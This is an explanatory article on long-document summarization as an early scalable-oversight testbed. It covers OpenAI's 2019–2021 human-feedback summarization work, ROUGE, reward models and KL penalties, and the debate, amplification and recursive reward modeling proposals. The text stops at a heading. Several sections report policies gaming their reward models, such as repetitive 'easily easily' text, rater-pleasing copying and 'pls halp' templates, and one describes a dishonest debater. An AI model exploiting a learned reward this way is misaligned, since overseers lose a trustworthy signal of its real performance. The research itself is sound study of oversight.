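# Long-document summarization as an early test of scalable oversight

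## Judging a summary without reading the source

Scalable oversight is the problem of giving an AI system a reliable training or evaluation signal on tasks that are too long or too hard for people to judge directly. The term also covers proposed methods for addressing the problem. Between 2019 and 2021, a group at OpenAI studied it by using human judgments of summaries to train language models to summarize Reddit posts, news articles and finally whole novels.

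A rater, someone whom researchers pay to write, compare or score outputs, may have to judge a 200-word summary of a novel she has never read. She can see right away if the sentences don't connect, or if a man called Tom appears without introduction and dies two lines later. But she can't tell whether Tom dies in the book, or whether the summary spends its 200 words on a subplot and leaves out the murder that the story is about.

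*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) distinguishes a summary's coherence, accuracy and coverage. Coherence is how easy the summary is to read on its own, accuracy is the degree to which its statements appear in the source, and coverage is how much of the source's important information it includes. A rater who has only the summary can judge only its coherence, because accuracy and coverage have to be checked against the source. To check a claim that a character dies, the rater may need only a single page, if she can find it, but to check that nothing important is missing, she needs to know everything that could have been included.

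Not having read the source can help a rater spot ambiguities in a summary that someone who already knew the story would resolve without noticing. Stiennon and colleagues brought out such ambiguities by asking their raters to write a "naive interpretation" of each summary before seeing the post behind it. The raters then read the post and compared the summaries, which was easy enough because the researchers had excluded posts longer than 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). For a novel, that second step takes "many hours" of reading per book, according to OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021).

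How much checking a summary needs also depends on how the system wrote it. An extractive summary copies sentences from the source. It can mislead by what it selects, but every sentence does appear in the source. An abstractive summary is new text, so it can compress a hundred pages into a line, but it can also make things up. Novels usually need abstractive summaries, because no sentence in a typical novel tells the reader what the book is about. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* that any one sentence of a story tends to describe something very small.

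### Counting shared words

Scoring summaries with a program is cheaper than using a human rater. The standard program has long been ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary that a person wrote earlier. One version counts shared single words, and another counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. A third finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.

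Suppose the reference summary reads "the sister forgives the brother" and a model writes "the brother forgives the sister". All five words and three of the four adjacent word pairs match, but the plot is backwards. "She pardons him" would have the plot right but score zero on ROUGE. ROUGE also requires someone to read the novel to write the reference.

Stiennon and colleagues measured how weak a proxy ROUGE is by checking how often it gave the higher score to whichever of two summaries their raters preferred. It did so about 57% of the time when the summaries came from models that had only learned to imitate human-written ones. When the summaries came from their better models, the figure fell to about 50%, roughly what chance would give. Even a good metric would not get close to 100%, because raters agreed with one another on 72% of comparisons in the training data.

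Researchers tried optimizing summaries for ROUGE by generating many candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. Human ratings of quality stopped rising sooner, and at a much lower level, than when they picked candidates with a model trained on human preferences.

### Learning from comparisons

That second model is part of a three-step method. The method starts with a language model that can already write passable summaries, usually because it has been trained to imitate examples that people wrote, which is called behavioral cloning. The model being trained to produce the outputs is called the policy.

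First, raters compare two summaries of the same text and choose the better one. Next, researchers use many of these choices to train a reward model, which predicts which summary people will prefer and can score any new one. Finally, they train the policy, the model that writes the summaries, through reinforcement learning. The policy generates summaries, the reward model scores them, and the training adjusts the policy by trial and error to score higher. The researchers can then collect comparisons of the new policy's summaries and repeat the process.

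The reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, and a policy trained against it for too long will learn to exploit its errors. In over-optimization, the reward model's score keeps rising while quality as people judge it falls. Stiennon and colleagues deliberately over-optimized against an early reward model, and at the extreme its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, a term in the training objective that lowers the policy's reward as it drifts from the model it started as. The penalty keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, and it discourages the policy from writing everything the same way.

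A language model can also provide the preferences in place of human raters, which is known as AI feedback. The criteria used with human raters are still in use. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026), for example, includes a prompt that defines coherence, accuracy and coverage for a model that then labels the summaries.

All of this depends on the choices in the first step. If the raters haven't read the novels, the reward model learns what looks good to people who haven't read them, and the policy learns to write summaries that appeal to those people. A smooth, confident summary that names the wrong murderer would score well, and no later step would catch the error.

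### The problem as posed in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses an office-cleaning robot to illustrate the general difficulty. The robot's owner wants, roughly, a result she would be happy with after spending a few hours looking over the office in detail. She can't spend those hours on every training example, so the training has to use quicker checks, such as whether she seems pleased when she walks in or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. A robot can pass these checks without doing what she wants, for example by sweeping its mess under the rug. The robot should also throw away stray candy wrappers but set aside a stray cellphone. The surest way to check that it has done so is to ask people whether they have lost anything, but it can ask only occasionally.

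Amodei and colleagues treated this as a question of how to use limited oversight well, combining a few thorough evaluations with many quick ones. They mainly suggested semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the system sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts but has to do well on all of them. It would have to learn which easily available signals predict the result of a thorough evaluation, and when they stop predicting it. As a first experiment, they proposed showing the system its reward on a random 10% of attempts at a simple control task and testing whether it learns nearly as fast as when it sees every reward. They also discussed giving the system rough information about its decisions in aggregate, and having a top-level agent delegate work to sub-agents and reward them for completing it.

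This version of the problem is an effort gap, meaning that the judge (the person or model that gives the verdict) could reach the right verdict with enough time but does not have that time. The rater who has not read the novel is in this position. With a week and a copy of the book, she would probably be a good judge of the summary.

A competence gap is worse, because the judge lacks the knowledge or ability to reach the right verdict even with ample time. For example, a person who can't program couldn't tell whether a page of raw machine code is safe to run, even with an extra week. The line is a little blurry, since the same person might be able to read the code after some years of study. Wu and colleagues draw much the same distinction when they write that a task can be hard to supervise because it takes a lot of time or because it requires specialized knowledge. Their example, a summary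 of an entire scientific sub-field, is hard to supervise for both reasons.

A competence gap is also hard to study, because experimenters need a way to tell when the judge is wrong. One approach is sandwiching, in which they test an oversight method on a task where the model outperforms unaided judges but experts can still check the result. A method that helps people who lack time may not help people who lack expertise, so the claim that it helps both needs a separate argument.

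### Three proposals from 2018

In 2018, three papers proposed ways for AI systems to help with their own supervision. Wu and colleagues drew on all three for their 2021 book experiment, in which models summarized passages of a novel and then summarized the summaries. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote two of the three papers, later led the team behind the 2020 summarization work, and Jan Leike, the first author of the third, worked on the book experiment.

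*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduced iterated amplification, which starts from task decomposition, the splitting of a task into smaller tasks whose answers help a person do or judge the whole. For example, a person comparing two designs for a transit system asks several copies of the current model about costs, risks and which passengers each design would serve, then combines the answers. The model trains to reproduce what this small team produced, and copies of the improved model join the next team, which can handle slightly harder questions. At the start the model answers at random and the person does all the work. Nobody has to read the whole of a hundred-page design document, because the person can look at small parts and pass narrower questions down. For a novel, the leaf tasks at the bottom would be summarizing passages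 of the original text, and the composition tasks above them would be summarizing sequences of lower-level summaries. The experiments covered only five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and used a hand-written algorithm in place of the person. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, and it needed tens of thousands of example decompositions where the other needed tens of millions of examples. Christiano and colleagues said that the experiments gave no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

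In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, with the win going to the one that a human judge decides gave the most true, useful information. In one example, the debaters are asked where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. The judge doesn't have to survey every consideration, only the one line of argument that two strong opponents chose to fight over. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, though they say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. They also list reasons to doubt human judges, including the tendency to accept arguments for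 what one already believes. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) noted that the original version assumed an honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. They designed new rules under which a polynomial number, which grows far more slowly with the size of the problem, is enough. Later experiments often compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for a single answer before the judge.

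Irving and colleagues had no debaters more capable than a person, so in their experiments they gave the debaters more information than the judge. The judge was a small image-recognition program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With pixels picked at random, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar, both looking at the whole image, each committed to a digit and took turns revealing pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of images. That is a large gain, but the judge's handicap was that most of the image was hidden, which makes it more like the rater who hasn't read the novel than the person trying to understand machine code.

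The third proposal, recursive reward modeling, extends the method of learning from comparisons. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, suggested training an assistant on an easier task with ordinary human feedback, then using it to help people evaluate the next, more capable system. In their example, a system learns to write fantasy novels. Evaluating it unaided would mean reading every book it wrote, so assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar and report on character development, and a person uses their work to score the book. This requires evaluation to be easier than production, which Leike and colleagues assume for many tasks but not all. The assistants must also cover every aspect that matters, because the new system may push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. One safeguard the paper suggests is another assistant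 that writes critiques, in this case pointing out aspects that the evaluation plan omits. The paper sets out a research direction and reports no trial of the recursion. It leaves open whether errors accumulate. For example, if a plot summary omits a murder, the person will score the novel without knowing about it, and the next system will learn from that score.

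## 2019: why summarization was chosen, and the models that learned to copy

All three proposals rely on people and AI systems exchanging questions, reports or arguments in ordinary language, but the experiments behind them used toy puzzles and pictures of digits. By late 2018, OpenAI's safety team was trying to move to language. Daniel Ziegler, a research engineer who had joined about four months earlier, described the plan in the podcast interview *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). The team had already trained a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip by showing a person two clips at a time and asking which was better. A formula for a good backflip is hard to write, and a few hundred of these choices worked better than trying.

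Ziegler wanted to use the same idea on language, as a step toward tasks that people care about more than robot backflips. He also thought people might eventually become unable to judge everything an AI system produced, and that methods like amplification could then help them. Language models weren't yet good enough for most of this, but starting early would leave more time to make the methods work.

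### Reasons given at the time and later

The first results came out in September 2019, when Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues published *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They trained a model on people's choices in four tasks. One task was to summarize Reddit posts, and another was to summarize news articles. In the other two, the model continued a passage of fiction, either cheerfully or with vivid physical description.

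The researchers wanted tasks where only a person can judge whether a result is good, and where automatic scores are poor proxies for what people want. They cited an earlier finding that training a summarizer on ROUGE alone can make its summaries worse. Their main safety argument was about language in general. People state their values in language, and an AI system that helps people supervise it has to explain things to them. The accompanying blog post, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), adds that learning from human judgments of language lets researchers include criteria such as "don't lie" in training.

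These arguments apply to many language tasks besides summarization, but summarization had the practical advantage of existing data. The Reddit dataset, TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), pairs posts with short summaries written by the posters, and the CNN/Daily Mail dataset pairs news articles with reference summaries. Ziegler and colleagues said they were interested in tasks where such data is missing or insufficient, but here the existing summaries gave them something to compare their models with.

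Some of the reasons for choosing summarization that now seem most natural came later. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues applied the complaint about proxies to summarization specifically, arguing that both ROUGE and human reference summaries are only rough proxies for summary quality. In 2021, Wu and colleagues chose to summarize whole novels because the summaries are slow and difficult for people to evaluate, and OpenAI presented that project as its first large-scale experiment in scaling alignment techniques. Researchers can make summarization harder to supervise by using longer texts, which is useful for studying oversight, but the 2019 team cut every post and article to 500 tokens, about a page.

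Paul Christiano, one of the paper's co-authors, gave a more modest reason for the choice than the later plan might suggest. In an interview with TIME after he had left OpenAI, he said that learning goals from people had worked reasonably well in games and simulated robotics, and that the next step was to try it on more interesting or realistic models.

### Turning choices into a score

The model was the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. For each text, a rater saw four candidate outputs and picked the best. Showing four at once made better use of the time she spent reading the text. The researchers also tried ratings from 1 to 10, but two good raters would often use the scale differently, and their scores drifted as the model's writing changed.

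Training a model to continue fiction in a given style required few of these four-way choices. After training on 5,000, the model beat the original GPT-2 in 88% of comparisons for cheerfulness and 86% for description, and training on 20,000 did not improve the results. For summarization, the researchers collected about 60,000 choices.

Even 60,000 choices are far too few to guide the policy directly, since it wrote about two million summaries during a training run. The reward model has to fill in the rest. It starts as a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer that outputs a single number, and it learns by minimizing this loss:

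$$\text{loss} = -\,\text{average of}\ \log \frac{e^{s_b}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}+e^{s_4}}$$

Here s_1 to s_4 are the reward model's scores for the four summaries, and s_b is the score of the one the rater picked. The average is over all recorded choices. Ziegler and colleagues printed the formula without the minus sign. Training minimizes the loss, so without the sign the reward model would learn to give the chosen summary the lowest score.

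Suppose the reward model scores four summaries at 2, 1, 0 and −1. Raising e to each score gives 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37, which add up to about 11.48. The model therefore predicts a 7.39/11.48, or 64%, chance that the rater will pick the top summary. If she does, the loss is −log 0.644 (using natural logarithms), which is 0.44. If she picks the bottom summary, which had a predicted chance of 3%, the loss is 3.44 and the scores have to change a lot more. A reward model that gave all four summaries the same score would have a loss of log 4, about 1.39.

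The data record which summary a rater picked but not why, so a rater who read carefully and one who only glanced leave identical records if they pick the same summary.

### Keeping the policy near its starting point

The policy then trains on the reward model's score minus the KL penalty:

$$R = r - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\rho}$$

Here r is the reward model's score for a summary, π is the probability that the policy would write that summary, and ρ is the probability that the original GPT-2 would. The constant β sets how much the difference between π and ρ matters. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.03 for Reddit posts and 0.1 for news articles.

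Suppose the reward model scores a 60-token summary at 2.0, and training has made each token 1.5 times as likely as it was under the original GPT-2. The ratios multiply, so the whole summary is now 1.5^60, or about 37 billion, times as likely. The penalty is β times the natural logarithm of that ratio, which is 24.3. With β at 0.03, the penalty is 0.73 and the final reward is 1.27. A duller summary that scores 1.5 and is no more likely than before has no penalty, so its final reward is higher. With β at 0.1, the first summary's final reward would be −0.43.

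The researchers also tried training without the penalty, using a classifier of positive and negative product reviews in place of human raters. The policy learned to write text such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which the classifier scored as 99.97% likely to be positive.

In one of the fiction tasks, a code change introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward, so the policy trained toward whatever raters liked least. That alone would usually produce gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy still wrote fluent English. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They later suggested letting any rater halt a run, much as a worker on a Toyota assembly line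 can pull a cord to stop the line.

### Collecting judgments during training

As the policy changes, it starts to write summaries unlike any that raters have judged, and the reward model's scores become less reliable.

In offline collection, raters judge only samples from the original GPT-2, and the researchers train the reward model once on those choices before training the policy against it. In online collection, raters keep judging new samples from the policy as it changes, and the researchers keep retraining the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues retrained theirs 19 times during each run. They collected labels faster early on, reaching three quarters of the planned total by the halfway point.

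For the fiction tasks, the choice between online and offline data collection made almost no difference. For summarization, online collection seemed to help. Ziegler and colleagues write in their introduction that raters preferred the online policy 71% of the time on Reddit posts, though their table of results gives 64% for what looks like the same comparison, and 65% for news. Raters preferred the online policy by either figure, and the offline policy often wrote inaccurate summaries. The researchers also warn that results varied a lot between training runs, and that they couldn't afford to repeat many runs with human raters.

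Online collection made it harder to supervise the raters. They worked through Scale AI, a data-labeling company, and OpenAI typically needed each answer within about 30 minutes. Scale mixed in test questions on which several of its trusted raters had agreed, and it removed freelancers who did badly on them. But by the time Scale identified a poor rater, some of their choices might already have gone into the reward model. Drops in quality often became apparent only after a run was over. Because the researchers had expected online collection to be crucial, they imposed the same fast turnaround on the offline experiments.

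### What the summarizers learned

The policies trained only on raters' choices copied most of their summary sentences directly from the source text, 98% for news articles and 71% for Reddit posts. In the table below, from OpenAI, "imitation" means behavioral cloning on the human-written reference summaries. The researchers checked accuracy themselves, on 30 texts from each dataset.

| Training | New sentences, Reddit | New sentences, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
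|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-2) | 96.3% | 91.7% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Imitation | 96.9% | 83.6% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Imitation, then raters' choices | 94.0% | 69.6% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Raters' choices only | 29.0% | 2.5% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

Copying can make summaries more accurate. The models that wrote their own sentences often swapped people's names or combined several sentences into a false one, while a sentence copied whole from an article is usually still true.

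The copying wasn't completely mechanical. On Reddit, 28.3% of summaries began with the same three words as the post, but this fell to 0.2% when the post opened with something like "hi" or "okay". For news, it fell from 77.6% to 1.4% when the article opened with a label and a colon. Ziegler and colleagues called their models "smart copiers", but cautioned that the original GPT-2 skipped these openings too, so the reward model may have learned only to favor copying.

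Raters preferred the copying model's summary to the human-written reference on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They also preferred it to the imitation model's summary on 97% of posts and 80% of articles, although the imitation model had higher ROUGE scores on both datasets.

Those numbers alone are not enough to show that the model writes better summaries than people do, because raters also slightly preferred a baseline that involves no learning to the trained model. The baseline, known as lead-3, copies the first three sentences of the text. The model, trained on 60,000 human choices, won only 45% of comparisons with lead-3 on Reddit posts and 40% on news articles.

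### Why the raters preferred copies

One explanation is that copying was the easiest way for the model to meet the raters' criteria. Scale's raters had to pick summaries that were useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on their own. They had to mark down information that wasn't in the text and, for news, any quotation that didn't appear there word for word. Nobody had told them to mark down copying. The original GPT-2 sometimes copied and tended to be accurate when it did, and training reinforced the copying.

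This explains why raters preferred copies to GPT-2's own inventions, but not why they preferred them to summaries written by people. Raters chose the first three sentences over the human reference on 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles. Journalists tend to put the main facts at the top, so this might be a sensible preference for news. Reddit users have no such habit, yet the preference was even stronger for their posts.

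Some of the Reddit reference summaries were terrible. For one long post about how a musician's songs affect the writer, the reference is "Emma music gud yes very love magic", and a rater could reasonably prefer almost any other summary. But OpenAI reported that when the researchers compared the summaries themselves, they found the references accurate and better at conveying the overall message.

The researchers suspected that many raters were using a shortcut. Raters wanted to work quickly, and checking whether a summary's sentences appear in the text takes a few seconds, while checking whether the summary is faithful requires reading the text. OpenAI summed up their likely rule as "if the summary copies, then select it." This was inferred from the raters' choices, which would have been much the same if they had sincerely thought that copying was the safest way to summarize.

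Neither technical safeguard helped much. The KL penalty did little to discourage copying, because sentences from a news article are fluent English and GPT-2 sometimes copied even before fine-tuning. Online data collection corrects a reward model whose scores no longer match raters' preferences, but here the raters did prefer the copies, so asking them again would only have confirmed that preference.

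### Raters and researchers disagreed

The agreement figures gave the researchers some warning. On Reddit summaries, two of the paper's authors picked the same summary out of four about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Even people who knew exactly what they wanted often disagreed, because one summary might leave out a main point while another got a detail wrong, and there is no fixed way to weigh one fault against the other.

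According to their appendix, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with their raters on Reddit summaries 38% of the time, while raters agreed with each other 46% of the time. The main text gives 46% as the rate between authors and raters. That number seems to come from the wrong row of the appendix, since the main text's figure for the cheerfulness task also matches the row for raters with each other.

If the appendix is right, raters agreed with each other about summaries somewhat more than they agreed with the authors. For cheerfulness the reverse was true, with 38% agreement among raters and 44% between raters and authors. This pattern is what one would expect if the raters shared a rule for judging summaries that the authors didn't. But the gap is small and the authors labeled only 100 examples per task, so this is weak evidence at most.

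If raters share a shortcut, neither their agreement nor a majority vote can reveal it. The researchers had three raters judge each final comparison and went with the majority, which removes some random mistakes but keeps any that most raters make. Scale's test questions had a similar weakness, since most of the answers came from other Scale raters.

Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people whose choices trained it. A high score shows only that the policy learned what those people reward, which may not be the right thing. Training also pushes the policy toward any quirk in how they work. The 96% win over human references is a good example. The researchers caught the problem because they also read the summaries and included a baseline crude enough to make the raters' preference look strange.

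They could do this because the texts were short. Anyone can read 500 tokens in a couple of minutes and see whether a summary misses the point. The raters could have done it too, with far less effort than a novel would take, but they had reasons to hurry, and their shortcut still became the model's target. With a novel, the shortcut would be much more tempting and much harder for the researchers to notice.

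The researchers blamed the quality of their data, which they thought online collection had made worse. They planned instead to collect judgments in large batches and train the policy between batches, which would leave time to check the raters' work. They also suggested asking raters to describe what is wrong with a summary or propose a correction, rather than choose a favorite. Two raters who disagree about a summary's worst fault may still agree that each has found a real one. The group's 2020 follow-up kept the comparisons but continually monitored how often raters agreed with researchers.

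## 2020: better raters, better summaries, and the limits of a learned reward

In their 2020 study, Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries of under 48 tokens that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". They hired raters because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves. They considered a summary good if it faithfully conveyed the post to someone who could read only the summary. Because the researchers' own judgment was the standard, a rater who disagreed with them was making a mistake, and they could measure how often this happened.

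"Learning to summarize from human feedback" used only Reddit posts for training, because copying the first three sentences of a news article already works so well as a summary. The filtered dataset contained 123,169 of about three million posts, each with a summary of 24 to 48 tokens written by the original poster. About two thirds of the posts were about relationships. The policies were GPT-3-style models with 1.3 billion or 6.7 billion parameters, first trained to imitate the posters' summaries.

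### Hiring and training the raters

OpenAI hired about 80 contractors through the labeling companies Scale and Lionbridge and the freelancing site Upwork, and paid them by the hour rather than by the comparison. New raters went through paid training, in which they sometimes learned right away which summary the researchers had picked and why. The researchers kept only those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. The written instructions gave the most weight to capturing the essence of the post, then to clarity and accuracy, and the least to style. Raters could ask questions in a shared chat room, and the researchers sometimes went over disagreements with them on video calls.

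Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare raters with one another. They occasionally answered the questions themselves, and they fired the weakest raters. To check whether standards might be drifting as raters got used to the work, they included comparisons between an imitation model's summaries and the posters' own in most batches. Each side's win rate stayed roughly constant.

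The researchers had time for all this checking because they had given up online collection. They sent out comparisons in large batches, retrained the reward model on everything collected so far, trained new policies against it, and put some of those policies' summaries into later batches. The first reward model was trained on about 10,800 comparisons and the last on about 65,000. Stiennon and colleagues admit that they had no systematic plan for which models' summaries to compare and chose what seemed best at the time.

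### Agreement between raters and researchers

When comparing two summaries from the smaller imitation model, a rater and a researcher picked the same one 77% of the time, two researchers 73%, and two raters 69%. Guessing would give 50%. The gap between the first two figures is within the margin of error, but the raters agreed with the researchers more than with one another. In 2019, raters had probably agreed with one another more than with the researchers, a hint that they shared a rule of their own.

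Majority votes now also helped. On part of the training data, taking the majority of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, which suggests that many of the raters' mistakes weren't shared. The researchers still usually collected only one opinion per comparison, because they wanted as many comparisons as possible. Leaving out the least confident judgments, or the raters who agreed least with the researchers, didn't make the reward model more accurate.

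Much of the remaining disagreement came from comparisons that are hard to judge. In one post, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 dreads shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law and is also having trouble with her bridal party. One summary mentions both problems but claims she has doubts about trying on dresses, which she doesn't quite say. The other says only that she will cry and offend her mother-in-law, which is accurate but leaves out most of the post. Four raters chose the first and three chose the second. The researchers also disagreed with one another on hard comparisons, though they agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed.

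Unlike the 2019 raters, those in 2020 gave low scores to simple copied summaries of Reddit posts, and the new policies didn't end up mainly copying. About 46% of the adjacent word pairs in the larger policy's summaries also appeared in the post, slightly less than the 49% for the imitation model it started from. Better rater training probably helped, but the group had also switched to much larger models and filtered out bad reference summaries, and it ran no experiment that changed only the raters.

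### From a choice to a reward

With two summaries per question, the reward model's loss is:

$$\text{loss} = -\,\text{average of}\ \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y_{\text{other}})\big)$$

Here x is the post, each y is a summary, and r is the reward model's score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the difference between two scores into a probability. This is the 2019 formula with two options where there had been four. (The conference version by Stiennon and colleagues also leaves out the minus sign, as the 2019 paper did.)

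Some edits that raters made to improve summaries show how the reward model works. In a summary about a crush, a rater changed "I don't like her" to "I still like her", and the model's score rose by 0.64. Since σ(0.64) is about 0.65, the model put the chance that a person would prefer the corrected version at 65%. If a person did prefer it, the loss would be −log σ(0.64), about 0.42. In another summary, a friend has smashed the poster's phone, and a rater changed "lost a good friend" to "lost a good phone". The score fell by 0.64, so the model gave the correction only a 35% chance. A vote for it would produce a loss of 1.06 and a larger adjustment to the scores.

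The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change it. The researchers therefore shifted the finished model's scores so that the reference summaries averaged zero. A summary that scores 1 then has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred to a reference that scores 0.

The reward model responded to more than surface features. The larger version scored an edited summary above the original 83% of the time, close to the 84% rate at which a separate group of people preferred the edit. When the researchers swapped who did what to whom in a summary, an error that barely changes a ROUGE score, it scored the correct version higher 97% of the time. But the reward model also had some odd preferences. When the researchers added "What should I do?" to reference summaries from a Reddit forum meant for embarrassing stories, not requests for advice, the smaller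 version scored the altered summary higher about two thirds of the time.

### Results on Reddit posts

Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter human-feedback model's summary to the poster's own on 61% of posts, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model's on about 70%. They preferred the summary from an imitation model ten times the size of the smaller human-feedback model on 43%. Stiennon and colleagues plot the rates for the 1.3- and 6.7-billion-parameter imitation models on a graph but don't print the numbers. They do report quality scores at the larger size. Raters gave a perfect overall score of 7 out of 7 to 45% of the human-feedback model's summaries, compared with 20% of the imitation model's and 23% of the posters' own.

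Coverage improved the most, and the models were all already fairly coherent. In one post, a woman with two jobs forgot to give one boss her schedule from the other, so she got no shifts that week. The larger imitation model wrote that she had "been scheduled for the wrong week", while the human-feedback model of the same size described this correctly. A rater who hadn't read the post would have had no reason to doubt either summary.

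Writing better summaries than the posters is fairly easy, since they were writing a quick line for Reddit, and OpenAI said its models had probably not reached human level. The people who judged the final summaries came from the same workforce whose choices had trained the models, an arrangement that Ziegler and colleagues had called perilous. It is less worrying here because the researchers checked some of the final judgments and agreed with 73% of them, about as often as raters agreed with one another.

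The training comparisons took thousands of hours of raters' time, which the same people could have spent writing excellent summaries for a model to imitate. The researchers couldn't afford to try both, so the study doesn't show that comparisons are the better way to spend the money. The method does seem to work outside OpenAI, since *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reports a close reproduction on Pythia, a family of openly available models.

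### How much of it was length

The human-feedback models wrote longer summaries than the posters did. Raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models ended up writing close to the maximum length.

To separate length from quality, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted which of two summaries a rater would choose, using only which models had written them and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. For summaries of equal length, the larger model's predicted win rate over the posters' summaries drops from 70% to about 65%. Length also explained about a third of the gap between the human-feedback and imitation models at that size.

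It may be wrong to discard this third, since a summary that uses the full 48 tokens allowed can cover more of the post, and raters may have been right to reward that. But the reward model overvalued length, so a policy trained against it could score higher by padding its summaries. When a rater had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version 76% of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

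Length mattered even more in some later work. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, 2023) replaced the learned reward with one based purely on length, in tasks that included dialogue and answering questions from the web, and reproduced most of the improvement over imitation models. Given that result, a model that still wins 65% of comparisons at equal length looks fairly good.

### Moving to news articles

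The researchers also ran the Reddit-trained models on news articles without any further training. Raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7.

| Summaries | Average length in characters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |
| T5, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on news summaries | 316 | 5.92 |
| Human references | 314 | 5.54 |
| 6.7B model imitating the news references | 300 | 5.40 |
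| 6.7B human-feedback model, trained on Reddit only | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B imitation model, trained on Reddit only | 127 | 4.41 |

The human-feedback model nearly matched a model of the same size trained on news, with summaries a little over half as long. OpenAI also said that, after controlling for length, the human-feedback model's summaries rated higher than the human references. That claim is shakier than the Reddit one because it relies on extrapolation. The model's score rose by 0.87 for every 100 extra characters, but the length of its summaries had a standard deviation of only about 30 characters. Estimating its score at the length of the references means extending that trend more than four standard deviations above its average length, to lengths it almost never wrote.

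As in 2019, copying the first three sentences won. This time the researchers checked 143 of the judgments to see whether the raters were taking a shortcut again. In 20 of them, raters had scored the copied sentences at least three points above the reference. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point, probably because news sites write these highlights for people who have already seen the headline. Ten contained information that wasn't in the article. The researchers concluded that the raters were mostly right, so some of the apparent laziness in the 2019 news results may have been fair judgment of bad references.

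### Training too hard against the reward model

To test how far they could trust the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an earlier version of it. They varied β, the strength of the KL penalty, and measured how far each policy moved from the imitation model it started as. This KL distance is the log-ratio in the penalty, averaged over summaries that the policy writes.

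A β of 0.10 gave a distance of 3.8, and a β of 0.05 gave 19. The policies used for the study's main results ended at distances of 18 for the smaller model and 14 for the larger. The most extreme policy reached about 250. Over a summary of 48 tokens, a distance of 14 means that each token is on average about 1.3 times as likely as it was under the starting model. At a distance of 250, each token is on average about 180 times as likely.

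Raters compared each policy's summaries with the ones the posters had written. At first the policies improved, as the reward model predicted. With more training, raters preferred the policies' summaries less often than predicted, and with still more, their preference for them fell while the predicted preference kept rising. According to OpenAI, the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the top 1% of the posters' summaries. Past that point, the reward model was scoring text for which it had been trained on few or no good examples.

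The paper prints eight of the extreme policy's summaries. They still give the rough gist of each post, but they all follow roughly the same template. Each one has three question marks in the middle, complains that something is "negatively effecting" something else, and ends by begging for help or advice, often with "pls halp". The summary of a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to take up gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" In another, a landlord who won't fix a fridge "stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair".

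The begging may have the same source as the reward model's bias toward "What should I do?" Many of the posts ask for advice, so a good summary often ends with a question. A reward model could easily learn to score pleas for help highly, and a policy optimized hard enough against it would then put one in every summary. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

Later studies mostly found the same rise and fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human raters and found that more comparisons and larger learned reward models reduced the damage. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar pattern on the same Reddit data with methods that use no separate reward model. *Better Call Reward* (2026) described a legal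 model whose accuracy fell by 43 percentage points as its answers grew longer and more lawyerly. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect reward doesn't always produce this curve, since an error that adds the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking.

### Every rater could read the post

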